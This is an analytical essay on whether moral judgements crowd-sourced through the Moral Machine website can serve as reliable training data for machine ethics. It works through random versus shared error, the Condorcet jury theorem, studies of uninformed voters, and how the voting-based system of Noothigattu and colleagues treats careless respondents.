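# Are Moral Judgements Crowd-Sourced from Poorly Informed Respondents Reliable Training Data for Machine Ethics?

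## The claim that careless and uninformed answers cancel out

Machine ethics is the attempt to build systems that take moral considerations into account when they make decisions. When a program matches donated kidneys to patients, or a driverless car can no longer avoid a crash, the system's decision determines who gains and who loses, so its designers need a basis for that decision. As Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) describe in their survey *Computational Machine Ethics*, designers can take a top-down approach and write down principles for the machine to apply, such as the laws of war or Kant's rule that one should act only on maxims one could will as universal laws. In the bottom-up approach, they collect examples of moral judgements from experts or the public and train a learning algorithm to find the pattern.

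Written principles are hard to apply. Philosophers disagree about which ones are right, and *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* (Sivill, 2019) gives this as the reason attention turned to methods without hard-coded rules. Principles are also abstract, so fitting them to a real situation takes a lot of human work, as Zhong and colleagues point out, and situations arise that no principle was written to cover. Following a simple principle can lead to actions that hardly anyone accepts. *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of taking a healthy patient's organs to save five other patients, which most people think immoral although it saves more lives.

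Collected judgements seem to avoid these difficulties, because nobody has to decide beforehand which theory is correct. Most existing datasets hold the judgements of the general population, and some are very large. Delphi, a language model that predicts moral verdicts, learned from 1.7 million annotations, as *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) reports. Much of this material is crowd-sourced, meaning that volunteers or paid respondents answer moral questions online and researchers use their answers as data. However, a system that learns its values from data can absorb whatever bias the data contain, as *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) notes.

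### The Moral Machine and the voting system

The best-known source of crowd-sourced moral judgements is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reproduces one of its dilemmas, in which the brakes of a self-driving car fail. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors see a picture of each outcome and click on one to answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" They see a full written description only if they press a button. After each session of 13 dilemmas, visitors see a summary of whom they spared and sacrificed, which they can share with their friends.

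A question of this form, with two options and a choice between them, is a pairwise comparison. By 2018 the site had collected 39.61 million decisions. A smaller set went into the system that Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) set out in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* and presented at a conference in 2018. It held 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 voters, or about 14 each, which is barely more than one session. Their starting point was that ethicists have debated the right principles for centuries without settling them, and that a machine could go by people's combined opinions instead. The system works in four steps:

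1. Data collection: voters make pairwise comparisons.
2. Learning: from each voter's choices an algorithm estimates that voter's feature weights, numbers that say how much each feature of an outcome (passengers or pedestrians, legal or illegal crossing, how many girls, doctors or dogs) counts for him or her.
3. Summarisation: the algorithm combines the individual weights, by taking their mean, into a summary model, a single set of weights that stands for all the voters.
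4. Aggregation: when a dilemma arises, the system uses the summary model and a voting rule to pick the outcome that the voters as a body would find least catastrophic.

The designers meant this as a last resort, for cases where every technical way of avoiding the crash has failed and the law gives no answer. Ariel Procaccia, one of the designers, told The Outline that the system was a proof of concept and not ready for deployment (*What would the average human do?*).

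### The concern and the reply

Noothigattu and colleagues, who designed the system, discuss careless voters first in their section on limitations. They write that Moral Machine users "may be poorly informed about the dilemmas at hand" or may decide too hastily, which in some cases could lead to inconsistent answers and poor models. They reply in one sentence that they believe "much of this noise cancels out in Steps III and IV", when the system combines the voters' weights and applies the voting rule.

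They wrote "much" rather than "all", and they stated the reply as a belief, with no measurement to support it. Their evaluation reports a figure of 98.2% for the real Moral Machine data, but this is the share of two-option test cases in which the summary model picked the same outcome as a vote among the voters' individual models. It doesn't show whether careless answers cancel out, because the summary model and the vote are both derived from the same clicks. Careless clicking could distort both without lowering the agreement between them.

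Directly after the reply, they turn to a different project, in which some of them applied the same approach to food donations with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit organisation in Pittsburgh. The voters were a few dozen people with a stake in the outcome: donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and staff. Noothigattu and colleagues describe these voters as "obviously well informed" and exceptionally thoughtful in their answers. Using such voters may well be a good way to deal with the concern, but it replaces the crowd, so it gives no evidence that the errors of 1.3 million website visitors cancel out.

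Conitzer and colleagues had already argued that a system that combines many people's moral views may turn out morally better than any single person, for example because "idiosyncratic moral mistakes" are "washed out in the aggregate". They were answering the objection that a machine which learns morality from people can at best become as moral as people are. The designers of the voting system quote the passage in their review of earlier work. It makes a bolder claim than their own reply, because it concerns mistakes about morality itself, while the designers had mentioned only noise.

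The claim is also limited to idiosyncratic mistakes, which one person makes and the people around them do not. It does not extend to mistakes that most people make together. A possible example of a shared mistake appears earlier in the same paper: two ways of describing one dilemma can produce consistently different answers. Conitzer (2023) later restated the claim in lecture slides, saying that the system might do better than any individual because the individual's errors are "voted out", but a vote can remove an error only if most voters do not share it.

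Some defences of lay opinion don't depend on errors cancelling out. *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, a chapter on the website of Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's creators, accepts that lay intuitions are "often untrained and uninformed" but argues that discarding them would be a grave mistake, because people who dislike a machine's ethics will opt out of using it. This is a reason to find out what the public thinks even if the public is wrong, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate as training data.

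### Inattention, ignorance and having no view

The concern is that respondents are poorly informed and short of time, and the reply treats the effects of both as noise. People who have no opinion on a question are also likely to give inconsistent answers. These problems have different causes, and their effects need not cancel equally well.

An inattentive answer is one that a respondent gives without reading or weighing the question. Sivill worries about such answers in the Moral Machine because the site collects its data through something close to a game, which participants may not take seriously or may get bored with partway through. Awad and colleagues accept that respondents could weigh up all the factors or follow a simple rule, such as always letting the car go onward. Someone who sincerely holds that rule can leave the same record as someone who has stopped looking at the pictures,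 so the clicks alone may not show which answers are inattentive.

Uninformed answers differ from careless ones because a respondent can pay close attention and still lack the facts. Some of those facts are on the site, behind the description button, but others are not available to anyone. Each dilemma presents the deaths as certain, an assumption that Awad and colleagues themselves call technologically unrealistic. The designers of the voting system list the lack of information about probabilities and degrees of harm among the weaknesses of their data. Before choosing to sacrifice the passengers, a respondent cannot find out whether they might survive the impact.

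Other respondents pay attention and understand the situation but have no view. Someone asked whether a car should spare a male athlete or a male executive, for example, may have no preference. The dilemma offers only two outcomes, so this person either leaves the site or clicks on one. The click is a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no view on the question. Facts and time might help such a person form an opinion. But the person has no opinion when clicking, so the answer can't misreport one, and it is not obvious what correcting it would mean.

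### Wrong by which standard

Whether an answer is an error depends on what it is supposed to measure (its target), and people who discuss the Moral Machine have different targets in mind.

The most modest target is the respondent's own considered judgement, meaning the answer they would give with the relevant facts, enough time and full attention. The worry that visitors do not think for long enough fits this target well, because a hasty click is wrong if the same person would have clicked on the other picture after a few minutes' thought.

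A system that acts on behalf of society needs the informed judgement of the whole population. This adds a source of error, because even a sample made up entirely of thoughtful people may not represent that population. The Moral Machine's visitors chose to take part. Awad and colleagues think these visitors probably resemble the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who take an interest in driverless cars, and they warn policymakers against treating the data as the final word on what societies prefer.

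The remaining target is the morally right answer, which the phrase "moral mistakes" implies. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) notes that Edmond Awad described the experiment's original purpose as purely descriptive, and asks how anyone could know that a decision the system chooses is moral. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that respondents may base their preferences on criteria unrelated to ethics. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, similarly objected in comments to The Outline that learning from a crowd makes a machine ethical or unethical in the same way that large numbers of people are.

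The preference for sparing the young shows how an answer could match people's considered judgement and still be morally wrong. In the Moral Machine data, the probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 greater than that of sparing older ones, one of the strongest effects that Awad and colleagues found. A German ethics commission had stated in 2017 that self-driving cars must not distinguish between people by age. A respondent might spare the child and make the same choice after thinking it over with all the facts. That answer contains no error when measured against the respondent's considered judgement, and none when measured against the population's judgement if most informed people agree. But it is still morally wrong if the commission is right.

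### Random and shared error

Suppose someone asks thirty strangers the time. Their watches are a little fast or a little slow, for no common reason, so the average answer will be close to the true time, and asking more strangers will tend to bring it closer. Now suppose everyone set their watches that morning by the station clock, which was five minutes fast. The average will also be about five minutes fast, even if the questioner asks a million people.

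The first group's watches show random error, meaning that each answer is as likely to miss the target in one direction as the other, independently of the other answers. The station clock produces shared error, meaning that many respondents miss in the same direction, so adding respondents does not remove the error. Anyone who calls the faults in crowd-sourced answers "noise" is assuming that they are mostly random.

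The same careless habit can produce random errors on one question and shared errors on another, so knowing that a respondent was careless does not settle which sort he or she made. A bored visitor to the Moral Machine, for example, might always let the car stay on course. The site decides at random which group survives if the car does nothing, so this habit spares the old about as often as the young, and many such visitors' errors about age point in both directions. But on whether the car should swerve at all, all their answers point the same way.

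Ignorance and prejudice raise the same difficulty. Procaccia told The Outline that if the system has to kill either a homeless person or someone who is not homeless, it kills the homeless person. This choice could match what the voters would say after reflection, or it could come from a bias that many of them would reject if they thought about it. The size of the dataset does not help determine which.

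### What each kind of evidence can test

Probability theory gives the conditions under which errors cancel, but it cannot show that real respondents meet them. In a simulation, researchers can test the voting system itself. They know each simulated voter's true feature weights, and can make some voters careless and measure how much the system's choices change. This is impossible with real voters, because nobody knows which outcome they would have chosen collectively if they had all answered well.

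Researchers can count the inattentive respondents in online samples and check whether their answers lean in some direction. To detect contradictions, they have to ask the same question more than once and measure response stability, the share of times a respondent gives their more frequent answer. The Moral Machine's records are of little use for this because the site draws 12 of the 13 dilemmas in a session from about 26 million possibilities, so a visitor will almost never see the same one twice. Measuring stability also doesn't reveal false beliefs, since a person who holds one can give the same mistaken answer every time.

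Experiments on wording, order and answer options can detect some of what repetition misses. If two similar groups get the same dilemma in different words and their answers differ by more than chance would explain, at least one wording has shifted many people's answers in the same direction. Comparisons with informed and reflective respondents are relevant to the first two targets, the individual's considered judgement and the informed judgement of the population, because they show what people say once they have had facts and time. They cannot establish that informed people are morally right, which requires moral argument. Audits of datasets and trained models examine which judgements became training data and what the models learned from them.

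## Theory: when averaging removes error and when it does not

Suppose a website asks many people to choose between two outcomes, A and B. Seventy percent of them read the question and weigh it, and each chooses A with probability 0.6. The other 30% click at random without reading the question, so each chooses A with probability 0.5. A's share of all the answers is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 57%.

A still wins, as the designers of the Moral Machine's voting system would expect. But its lead over an even split has fallen from 10 percentage points to 7, and a smaller lead is harder to tell from chance. A common standard requires a lead of at least twice the standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in a share. This takes about 4p(1 − p)/(p − ½)² answers, where p is A's share, or 96 answers when p is 0.6 and about 200 when p is 0.57. A popular website can easily collect twice as many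 answers. Even if 90% of the respondents flipped coins, A would get 51%, and about 10,000 answers would be enough to detect the lead.

Extra answers only make the estimate of 57% more precise, though, and do not recover the original 60%. Coin flips pull any result towards an even split, so the most common answer stays the same, but its majority looks smaller than it is.

Now suppose the careless 30% choose A only one time in five, perhaps because something in the picture of B draws their attention. A's share becomes 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48, so B wins even though most of the people who thought about the question chose A. Adding respondents does not fix this. A may win in a small sample by luck, but this becomes less likely as the sample grows.

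The careless respondents in this example reverse the result if they choose A less than about 27% of the time. If more than about 71% of the attentive respondents chose A, it would keep its majority even if every careless respondent chose B. In the Moral Machine, respondents spared the young over the old in roughly three in four choices. If 30% of all choices had been careless and every one of those had favoured the young, about 64% of the remaining choices would still have favoured the young. Carelessness on that scale could therefore not have created this preference, though it could decide a closer question.

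### The Condorcet jury theorem

The example measures the crowd against what attentive respondents chose. A theorem that the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785 concerns a group that is trying to find a correct answer. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann set out its modern form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). A group chooses between two options by majority vote, and one of the options is correct however people vote. The theorem has two assumptions:

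- Competence: each voter has the same probability p of choosing the correct option, and p is greater than ½.
- Independence: whether one voter is right has no bearing on the probability that another is right.

If both hold, the probability that the majority is correct rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1 as the group grows. With many votes, the share that are correct settles near p, so it is a majority if p is above ½.

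The table gives the probability that the majority is right for two group sizes and several levels of individual competence, including the 57% and 48% from the example.

| Probability that one voter is right | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.57 | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.55 | 84% | 99.9% |
| 0.48 | 34% | 10% |
| 0.45 | 16% | under 0.1% |

A voter with a competence of 0.55 is right 55% of the time, but a majority of 1,001 such voters is almost always right. If each voter's competence is 0.45, the majority is right less than once in a thousand votes. The theorem is therefore as good a reason to distrust large crowds on questions where p is below ½ as it is to trust them where p is above ½.

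Even if voters differ in competence, a very large group is practically certain to be right as long as their average competence is above ½, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, although adding a voter to a smaller group may make it less likely to be right. The philosopher James Hawthorne uses such results to defend voting. He argues that a large electorate is extremely likely to pick the better of two policies if its average competence is a little above chance and people vote on their own best judgement instead of following a faction.

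Independence is harder to defend. Dietrich and Spiekermann warn that people who don't influence one another can still make errors with common causes, such as the same evidence, the same concepts, or the same noise and heat in the room. If one juror gets the verdict wrong, the evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the other jurors are more likely to be wrong too. Most visitors to the Moral Machine never meet, and each clicks alone, but everyone who faces a given dilemma sees the same drawings, and many visitors grew up with similar ideas about age, sex and status.

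One way to preserve independence is to look only at cases with the same common causes. Among trials with the same evidence, the jurors' remaining errors may well be independent. But the competence assumption must then hold for each such group of trials, including those in which a convincing witness lied and most jurors will probably be wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. Taking more common causes into account makes independence more plausible, but makes it less plausible that voters are always more likely to be right than a coin flip.

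They answer it with a theorem that allows competence to fall below ½ on some questions, provided that it is above ½ by any given amount at least as often as it is below ½ by that amount. Larger groups then still do at least as well as smaller ones, but their reliability levels off below 100%. Suppose p is 0.6 on three quarters of questions and 0.4 on the rest. The average is 0.55, and 1,001 fully independent voters of that competence would be right 99.9% of the time. In this case, however, even a very large crowd gets only the easier three quarters right, so its reliability levels off at 75%. A group of 101 reaches about 74%, so adding a million more voters improves reliability by only about one percentage point.

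### How many independent people a crowd is worth

The same limit appears when respondents give numbers, such as ratings of how wrong an act is. Let each respondent's rating miss the target by an error with variance σ², a measure of how widely the errors spread. Let ρ be the correlation between any two respondents' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. For n respondents, the variance of the average error is

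σ²[(1 − ρ)/n + ρ].

The formula comes from adding the n individual variances to the n(n − 1) covariances between pairs of respondents, each equal to ρσ², and dividing the total by n². When ρ is positive, each error can be interpreted as the sum of a personal part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ², and a part common to everyone, with variance ρσ². Averaging divides the variance of the personal part by n and leaves the common part unchanged, which gives the formula's two terms.

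The average judgement of n people is therefore as precise as that of n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent people. If ρ is 0.05, meaning that a twentieth of the variance is common to everyone, then 100 people are equivalent to about 17 independent ones, and 1,000 people to just under 20. No crowd can be equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent people, which is 20 in this case. At this correlation, the 1.3 million voters behind the Moral Machine's voting system would give an average no more precise than that of 20 independent people. At a correlation of 0.001, they would be equivalent to about 1,000.

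The formula covers only errors that vary between respondents. If every respondent rates every harm to animals two points too low on a ten-point scale, the average is also two points too low, but the variance is unchanged. The version of the jury theorem for numerical estimates therefore also has to assume that people's estimates are correct on average. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this condition suspicious, and it comes close to assuming that there is no shared error.

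### The dispute over uninformed voters

Whether real people's errors are mostly personal or mostly shared is an empirical question. Political scientists and economists have argued about it for decades in the case of voters, many of whom know little about politics.

The best-known case for cancellation comes from *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (Page and Shapiro, 1988). Page and Shapiro collected American opinion surveys from 1935 to the late 1980s and found 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had asked more than once. On 58% of these, the public's answers never changed by as much as 6 percentage points, the smallest change that they could confidently distinguish from sampling error. Of the 556 significant changes, nearly half were smaller than 10 points. Opinion swung back and forth on only 18% of the 173 questions that had been repeated often enough to show whether it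 did.

Earlier surveys had found that individuals' answers were often unstable, so Page and Shapiro had to explain why collective opinion was stable. They thought this was probably because "random measurement errors cancel out across many respondents" and people's temporary changes of mind offset each other. They rejected the idea that everyone was answering at random, as if flipping a coin, because that would produce even splits and many of the results were lopsided. They used an extension of Condorcet's theorem to explain why the public might be wise as well as steady.

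Their figures are good evidence that random error cancels, but stability is weak evidence of accuracy. If the careless 30% lean towards B, the survey would find 48% for A every time someone repeated it. Page and Shapiro also found that opinion usually moved sensibly when circumstances changed. For example, fewer Americans wanted to spend money on the space programme during a recession. But they judged whether a change was sensible by the information that the American media had given people, and they feared that this information was biased, citing the official deceptions over the Vietnam War. If millions of people form their opinions from the same misleading reports, their errors have a common cause of the kind that Dietrich and Spiekermann describe.

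In *Uninformed votes* (1996), the political scientist Larry Bartels tested whether voters' errors cancel out, using surveys from the six American presidential elections between 1972 and 1992. He estimated how each voter would have voted if fully informed, based on how votes varied with political knowledge among people with similar social and demographic characteristics. An individual's probability of voting for a candidate differed from the informed estimate by about 10 percentage points on average. If the errors had cancelled out, the difference in the total vote would have been close to zero. Combining the votes reduced the difference, but incumbent presidents still did almost 5 points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democratic candidates almost 2 points better.

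Bartels restated the individual result in a later newspaper article, *How smart is the American voter?*, writing that people's actual choices fell about halfway between fully informed choices and coin flips. Coin flips alone would not have favoured incumbents in election after election. The method's weakness is that Bartels had to estimate how fully informed voters would choose. Well-informed people may differ from their uninformed neighbours in ways the surveys did not record, and if so, some of the gap is due to those differences rather than to information.

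Scott Althaus (1998) found similar distortions in opinions on policy. In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, he simulated fully informed answers to policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies and compared them with the actual answers. He concluded that surveys often misrepresent the mix of opinions in a society, because political knowledge is low on average and some social groups have much less of it than others.

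When knowledge is spread unevenly, even fair coin flips can change the winner. Suppose half of a population is well informed, and 70% of that half favour A. In the other half only 20% would favour A if they knew the facts, so A would get 45% overall and lose. But people in this second half know so little that they answer by coin flip 60% of the time. A then gets 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 38% of their answers and 54% of all answers, and wins. The result changes because most of the people who guess would have chosen B if informed. Coin flips were harmless in the first example only because the careless respondents would have had the same views as everyone else if they had paid attention.

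The economist Bryan Caplan went furthest in rejecting the idea that voters' errors cancel out. In his lecture notes, *Systematic Bias Versus the Miracle of Aggregation*, he accepts that millions of random errors would average out and leave an electorate that behaves as if it were fully informed. But he denies that the errors are random. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, he writes that voters' mistakes "do not cancel each other out; they compound."

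Some of Caplan's evidence compares beliefs with known facts. In one survey, 41% of Americans named foreign aid as one of the two largest items in the federal budget, and only 14% named Social Security, the state pension programme, which is far larger. For questions whose answers can't simply be looked up, he compared the public with experts, using a survey that, according to his notes, covered 1,510 members of the general public and 250 economists with doctorates. Asked whether "too many immigrants" was a reason the economy was not doing better, 47% of the public called it a major reason, while 80% of the economists said it was not a reason at all.

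Caplan checked whether economists' own biases explain the gap between their views and the public's, since economists are well paid, have secure jobs and may lean to the right. When he adjusted statistically for income, income growth, job security, gender and race, the gap shrank only a little. When he adjusted for party and ideology, it grew slightly, because the typical economist in the survey was a moderate Democrat. These checks make self-interest an unlikely explanation for most of the gap, but they can't show that the economists were right, and Caplan accepts that experts have been wrong before.

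His explanation for the shared errors may also apply to moral data. A voter who holds a false but emotionally satisfying belief faces almost no consequences for it, because a single vote hardly ever changes an election, and so has little reason to give it up. The same belief satisfies many people, so their errors go in the same direction. A visitor to a website that asks about imaginary crashes also faces no consequences for a wrong answer.

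Together, these studies show that random error cancels in large samples, but a substantial shared error can remain. They concern votes, policies and economic beliefs. How far their findings apply to moral judgements depends on what would count as a correct answer.

### Competence for each target

If the target is the respondent's own considered judgement, competence above ½ means that a respondent's click is more likely than not to match what they would have chosen after reflection. Most people probably meet this standard. Even someone who attends to half of the dilemmas and flips a coin on the rest gives the considered answer 75% of the time.

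But Condorcet's theorem assumes that one option is correct for everybody, and here the correct answer differs from person to person. The majority can therefore be wrong even when every respondent is competent, as in the example with the two halves of a population. Everyone in the well-informed half gives their considered answer. People in the other half do so 70% of the time, because they know enough in 40% of cases and guess right in half of the rest. Nobody's competence is below 0.7, but A wins the vote even though B is the considered answer of 55% of the population.

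The informed judgement of the population does provide a single correct option, the one most people would choose if they had the facts. Althaus's later book, *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003), quotes a demanding definition of informed preferences by the political scientist Jane Mansbridge: those people would have with perfect information, including what they would know in retrospect after living through the results of each choice. Such knowledge is hard even to imagine for a dilemma about a fatal crash.

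Competence for this target depends on how much people agree as well as how well they think. If an informed population would split 55 to 45, a typical member who has all the facts and has thought carefully has a competence of only 0.55. A small shared error is then enough to push average competence below ½. If 80% would agree after reflection, the same error changes the size of the majority but not which option wins. Crowd-sourced answers are therefore least reliable on the questions that divide people most, where designers also most need guidance.

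### Moral truth and shared prejudice

When the target is the morally right answer, competence above ½ means that a respondent is more likely than not to choose the right option. In *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption of these theorems. In their encyclopedia article, they add that this assumption does not require moral facts independent of all human thought. A standard that a society has constructed for itself would also be enough, as long as it existed before the vote and did not depend on the result.

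Suppose a car can save either two homeless people or one person who has a home, and that it is right to save the two. If many respondents care much less about homeless people, the average probability of choosing correctly might be 0.45. The majority in a large crowd of such respondents would then almost never be right. Removing careless respondents would not help, since the prejudiced ones may have studied the pictures closely and understood the crash. The prejudice undermines both of Condorcet's assumptions, because it is a common cause of many people's errors and lowers their competence on the questions it affects.

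A prejudice that nearly all respondents share is also hard to detect from their answers. Random errors make respondents disagree, so a researcher can see there is a problem. A shared prejudice makes them agree, which a designer could easily mistake for reliability.

Defenders of crowds can reply that such questions are exceptions. The political theorist Landemore argues in *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds* that, under certain reasonable conditions, majority rule gives a group its best chance of choosing the right one of two options. Most moral questions may be easy, and if people are right more often than wrong across the whole range, a crowd will do better overall than its typical member. The theorem that allows for misleading questions supports this reply, but it also implies that the crowd's remaining errors will be concentrated on questions where people share a prejudice, and those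 errors will repeatedly harm the same people. A system that makes thousands of decisions could have a good average record and still treat homeless people unjustly every time.

Another reply is that people have different prejudices. If some respondents undervalue the old and others undervalue the young, their errors can offset each other, and a varied crowd may be competent on average even if most of its members are biased. Conitzer and colleagues' claim that idiosyncratic moral mistakes cancel out depends on this. Errors offset each other to the extent that the crowd is varied, and adding more people of the same kind does not make it more varied. Respondents could also discuss the question first. Dietrich and Spiekermann think discussion usually improves people's judgements, although it can also spread misleading evidence and start cascades of opinion.

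The most persuasive defence of relying on the crowd is that the alternatives are flawed too. Conitzer, who considers learning from people perhaps the most promising approach for now, grants in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* that human moral decision making is "surely not perfect". System designers and ethicists also have prejudices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people may be better judges than others but argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so the people left out could rightly object to being ruled by those chosen. This is a serious reason not to hand moral questions to a small group of supposed experts, but it concerns fairness and the limits of our knowledge, and does not show that the crowd's competence is above ½.

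Some work on machine ethics overlooks the problem by treating the crowd's choice as an estimate of moral truth. In *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022) look for voting rules whose results come as close as possible to an "approximate" ground-truth ethical principle. They prove that, for preference models of the kind used in the Moral Machine's voting system, many rules pick the same winner if the preferences meet a consistency condition. But in their proofs, one option counts as better than another if more people prefer it or if people rank it higher, so several rules can agree on an option that is morally wrong.

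### Whose views count

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that calling a crowd wise presupposes an ethical standard. He examines proposals for AI that acts on the combined ethical views of society. One justification for them is that many people together reach better results than one person. Judging which results are better requires a standard, and using the crowd's combined view as that standard would be circular, so designers must rely on an ethical view they already hold. Another justification is procedural, that people should have a say in decisions that affect them and designers should not impose their own ethics. Baum points out that the two justifications conflict, because the claim that crowds are wise relies on the kind of prior ethical view that the procedural justification tries to avoid.

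Designers who prefer the procedural justification still have ethical choices to make. Baum groups these under standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what they are) and aggregation (how to combine them). The Moral Machine's voting system counts people who chose to visit a website, measures their views by their clicks on pictures, and combines those views by averaging feature weights and applying a voting rule.

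Designers can't settle standing by a vote, because someone must first decide who can vote. Baum's example is women's suffrage: in the United States and elsewhere, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. A large sample doesn't settle the question either. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and a system that leaves children out may learn different values from one that includes them. People not yet born can't answer a questionnaire. Baum also asks whether animals should count, which matters for robots that manage livestock. If they should, humans would have to judge on their behalf.

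Standing also determines which answers are errors. In the example with the two halves of a population, A is the right answer if only the well-informed half counts, since 70% of them prefer it. If everyone counts, B is right, because 55% of the population would choose it if they had the facts. Nobody can tell whether errors cancel without first deciding whose judgement the answers are supposed to measure.

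A similar difficulty is that people's values can look different depending on how they are measured. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her driving will go fast, while one that learns from her questionnaire answers will save energy, and either could be said to reflect her true view. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The estimated rates ran from −6%, which makes the future worth more than the present, to infinity, which makes it worth nothing, and much of this variation seems to come from differences in method. Measuring what people would think after long reflection would not necessarily help. Baum mentions the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded through careful reasoning that it is wrong to have children, and suggests that Benatar's earlier views were probably better.

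Majority preferences can contradict each other even when they are measured perfectly. Baum illustrates this with Condorcet's paradox. One person prefers A to B and B to C, a second prefers B to C and C to A, and a third prefers C to A and A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever option wins, a majority prefers another. None of these people has made a mistake, so a larger sample has no error to remove, and someone has to choose a rule for breaking the cycle.

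## Simulation and model tests: what the voting system does with a careless voter

The Moral Machine's voting system never has to break a cycle like this one, because it combines its voters' preferences into a single set of feature weights before it makes any decision. Those weights give each outcome one score, so the outcomes can always be ranked. If careless answers cancel out, they must do so earlier, when the system fits weights to each voter's clicks and averages those weights across voters.

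### From clicks to a decision

Noothigattu and colleagues describe each outcome with 23 features: whether the characters are in the car or on the road, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of 20 character types, and how many there are in total. In the examples below, the features describe the group that an outcome spares, so a positive weight means the voter wants to save such characters.

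Multiplying each feature by the voter's weight for it and adding up the results gives the outcome's score, written β·x, where β is the list of weights and x the list of features. The model does not assume that people always choose the outcome with the higher score. It adds to each score a random amount from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with variance ½, and the voter picks whichever total is higher. The probability that the voter picks outcome x over outcome z is then

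Φ(β·x − β·z),

where Φ(t) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. If the scores are equal, the voter picks each outcome half the time. A lead of 1 raises the probability to 84%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 98%.

The system uses maximum likelihood to learn each of the 1.3 million voters' weights separately, finding the weights β that make the voter's clicks most probable. It does this by maximising the sum of log Φ(β·x − β·z) over the voter's comparisons, where x is the outcome the voter chose and z the one the voter rejected. It then takes the plain mean of all the voters' weights. In a dilemma, it scores each available outcome with the mean weights and picks the highest. The designers chose the mean because it keeps each outcome's score as close as possible to the average of the voters' own scores, and because there is no time in an emergency for a car to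 run millions of separate models.

### Why common voting rules agree

In an ordinary election, different voting rules can produce different winners from the same ballots. Plurality counts only first choices, while the Borda count gives an option points for its place in every ranking. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that common rules produce the same winner when applied to the summary model.

The summary model describes an imaginary electorate in which each voter ranks the outcomes by mean score plus random noise. The noise has the same spread for every outcome, so if outcome A has a higher mean score than outcome B, any ranking that places A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. A voting rule will therefore put the top-scoring outcome first, or tied for first, if it treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for moving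 up a ranking. Plurality, the Borda count and many other common rules meet these conditions.

The theorem applies to ballots that come from one set of weights. Real voters with different values could still produce a cycle, or ballots on which the voting rules disagree. The theorem also limits the designers' claim that noise cancels out in Steps III and IV. Step IV only picks the highest score under the mean weights, so it can't remove an error in the mean. Any cancelling has to happen when the weights are averaged, though a remaining error may do no harm in Step IV if the scores are far apart.

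### Three careless voters

The formulas in Noothigattu and colleagues' paper determine how their voting system handles careless voters, although the paper does not examine this. The three cases below are this report's own derivations from those formulas.

The simplest careless voter flips a coin for every dilemma. Any sequence of choices is then as likely as the one with every choice reversed. Reversing every choice reverses the sign of every fitted weight, provided the fitting program treats positive and negative numbers alike. A coin-flipper's weights are therefore symmetric around zero, and over many coin-flippers they average close to zero. If 30% of voters are coin-flippers, the mean weights shrink to about 70% of what they would be without them. Every score shrinks in the same proportion, so the order of the outcomes does not change. With 1.3 million voters, the chance variation that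 the coin-flippers leave in the mean is about one two-thousandth of the typical size of a single coin-flipper's weights.

The designers' reply is correct for this voter as long as carelessness is unrelated to people's views. If the two are related, the mean weight can have the wrong sign. Suppose 60% of voters have a true weight of −2 on some feature and the other 40% have +2, so the true mean is −0.4. Only the 60% are careless, and they flip a coin on six questions in ten. When two outcomes differ by one unit of the feature, these voters make their considered choice 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 69% of the time, and with enough answers the system would fit them a weight of about −0.5. The mean becomes 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 0.5 = +0.5.

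The second careless voter always clicks the picture on the left. If that picture usually showed the younger group being spared, this habit would look like a preference for the young. Awad and colleagues report in their supplementary material that the site assigns the left and right positions at random to avoid this bias. A left-clicker's choices are therefore unrelated to the characters, and the fitted weights cancel out, as they do for a voter who flips a coin. The mobile version shows one outcome by default and lets visitors switch to the other, so someone who always accepts the default is harmless if the site also chooses the default at random.

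The bored visitor who always lets the car stay on course is harmless too. That habit favours no group of characters, and the system can't record it because staying or swerving is not among the 23 features. For the same reason, the system discards the sincere moral view that a car should never swerve into people, and treats someone who holds it like someone flipping a coin. The loss is probably small, since respondents overall chose inaction only 6 percentage points more often than action.

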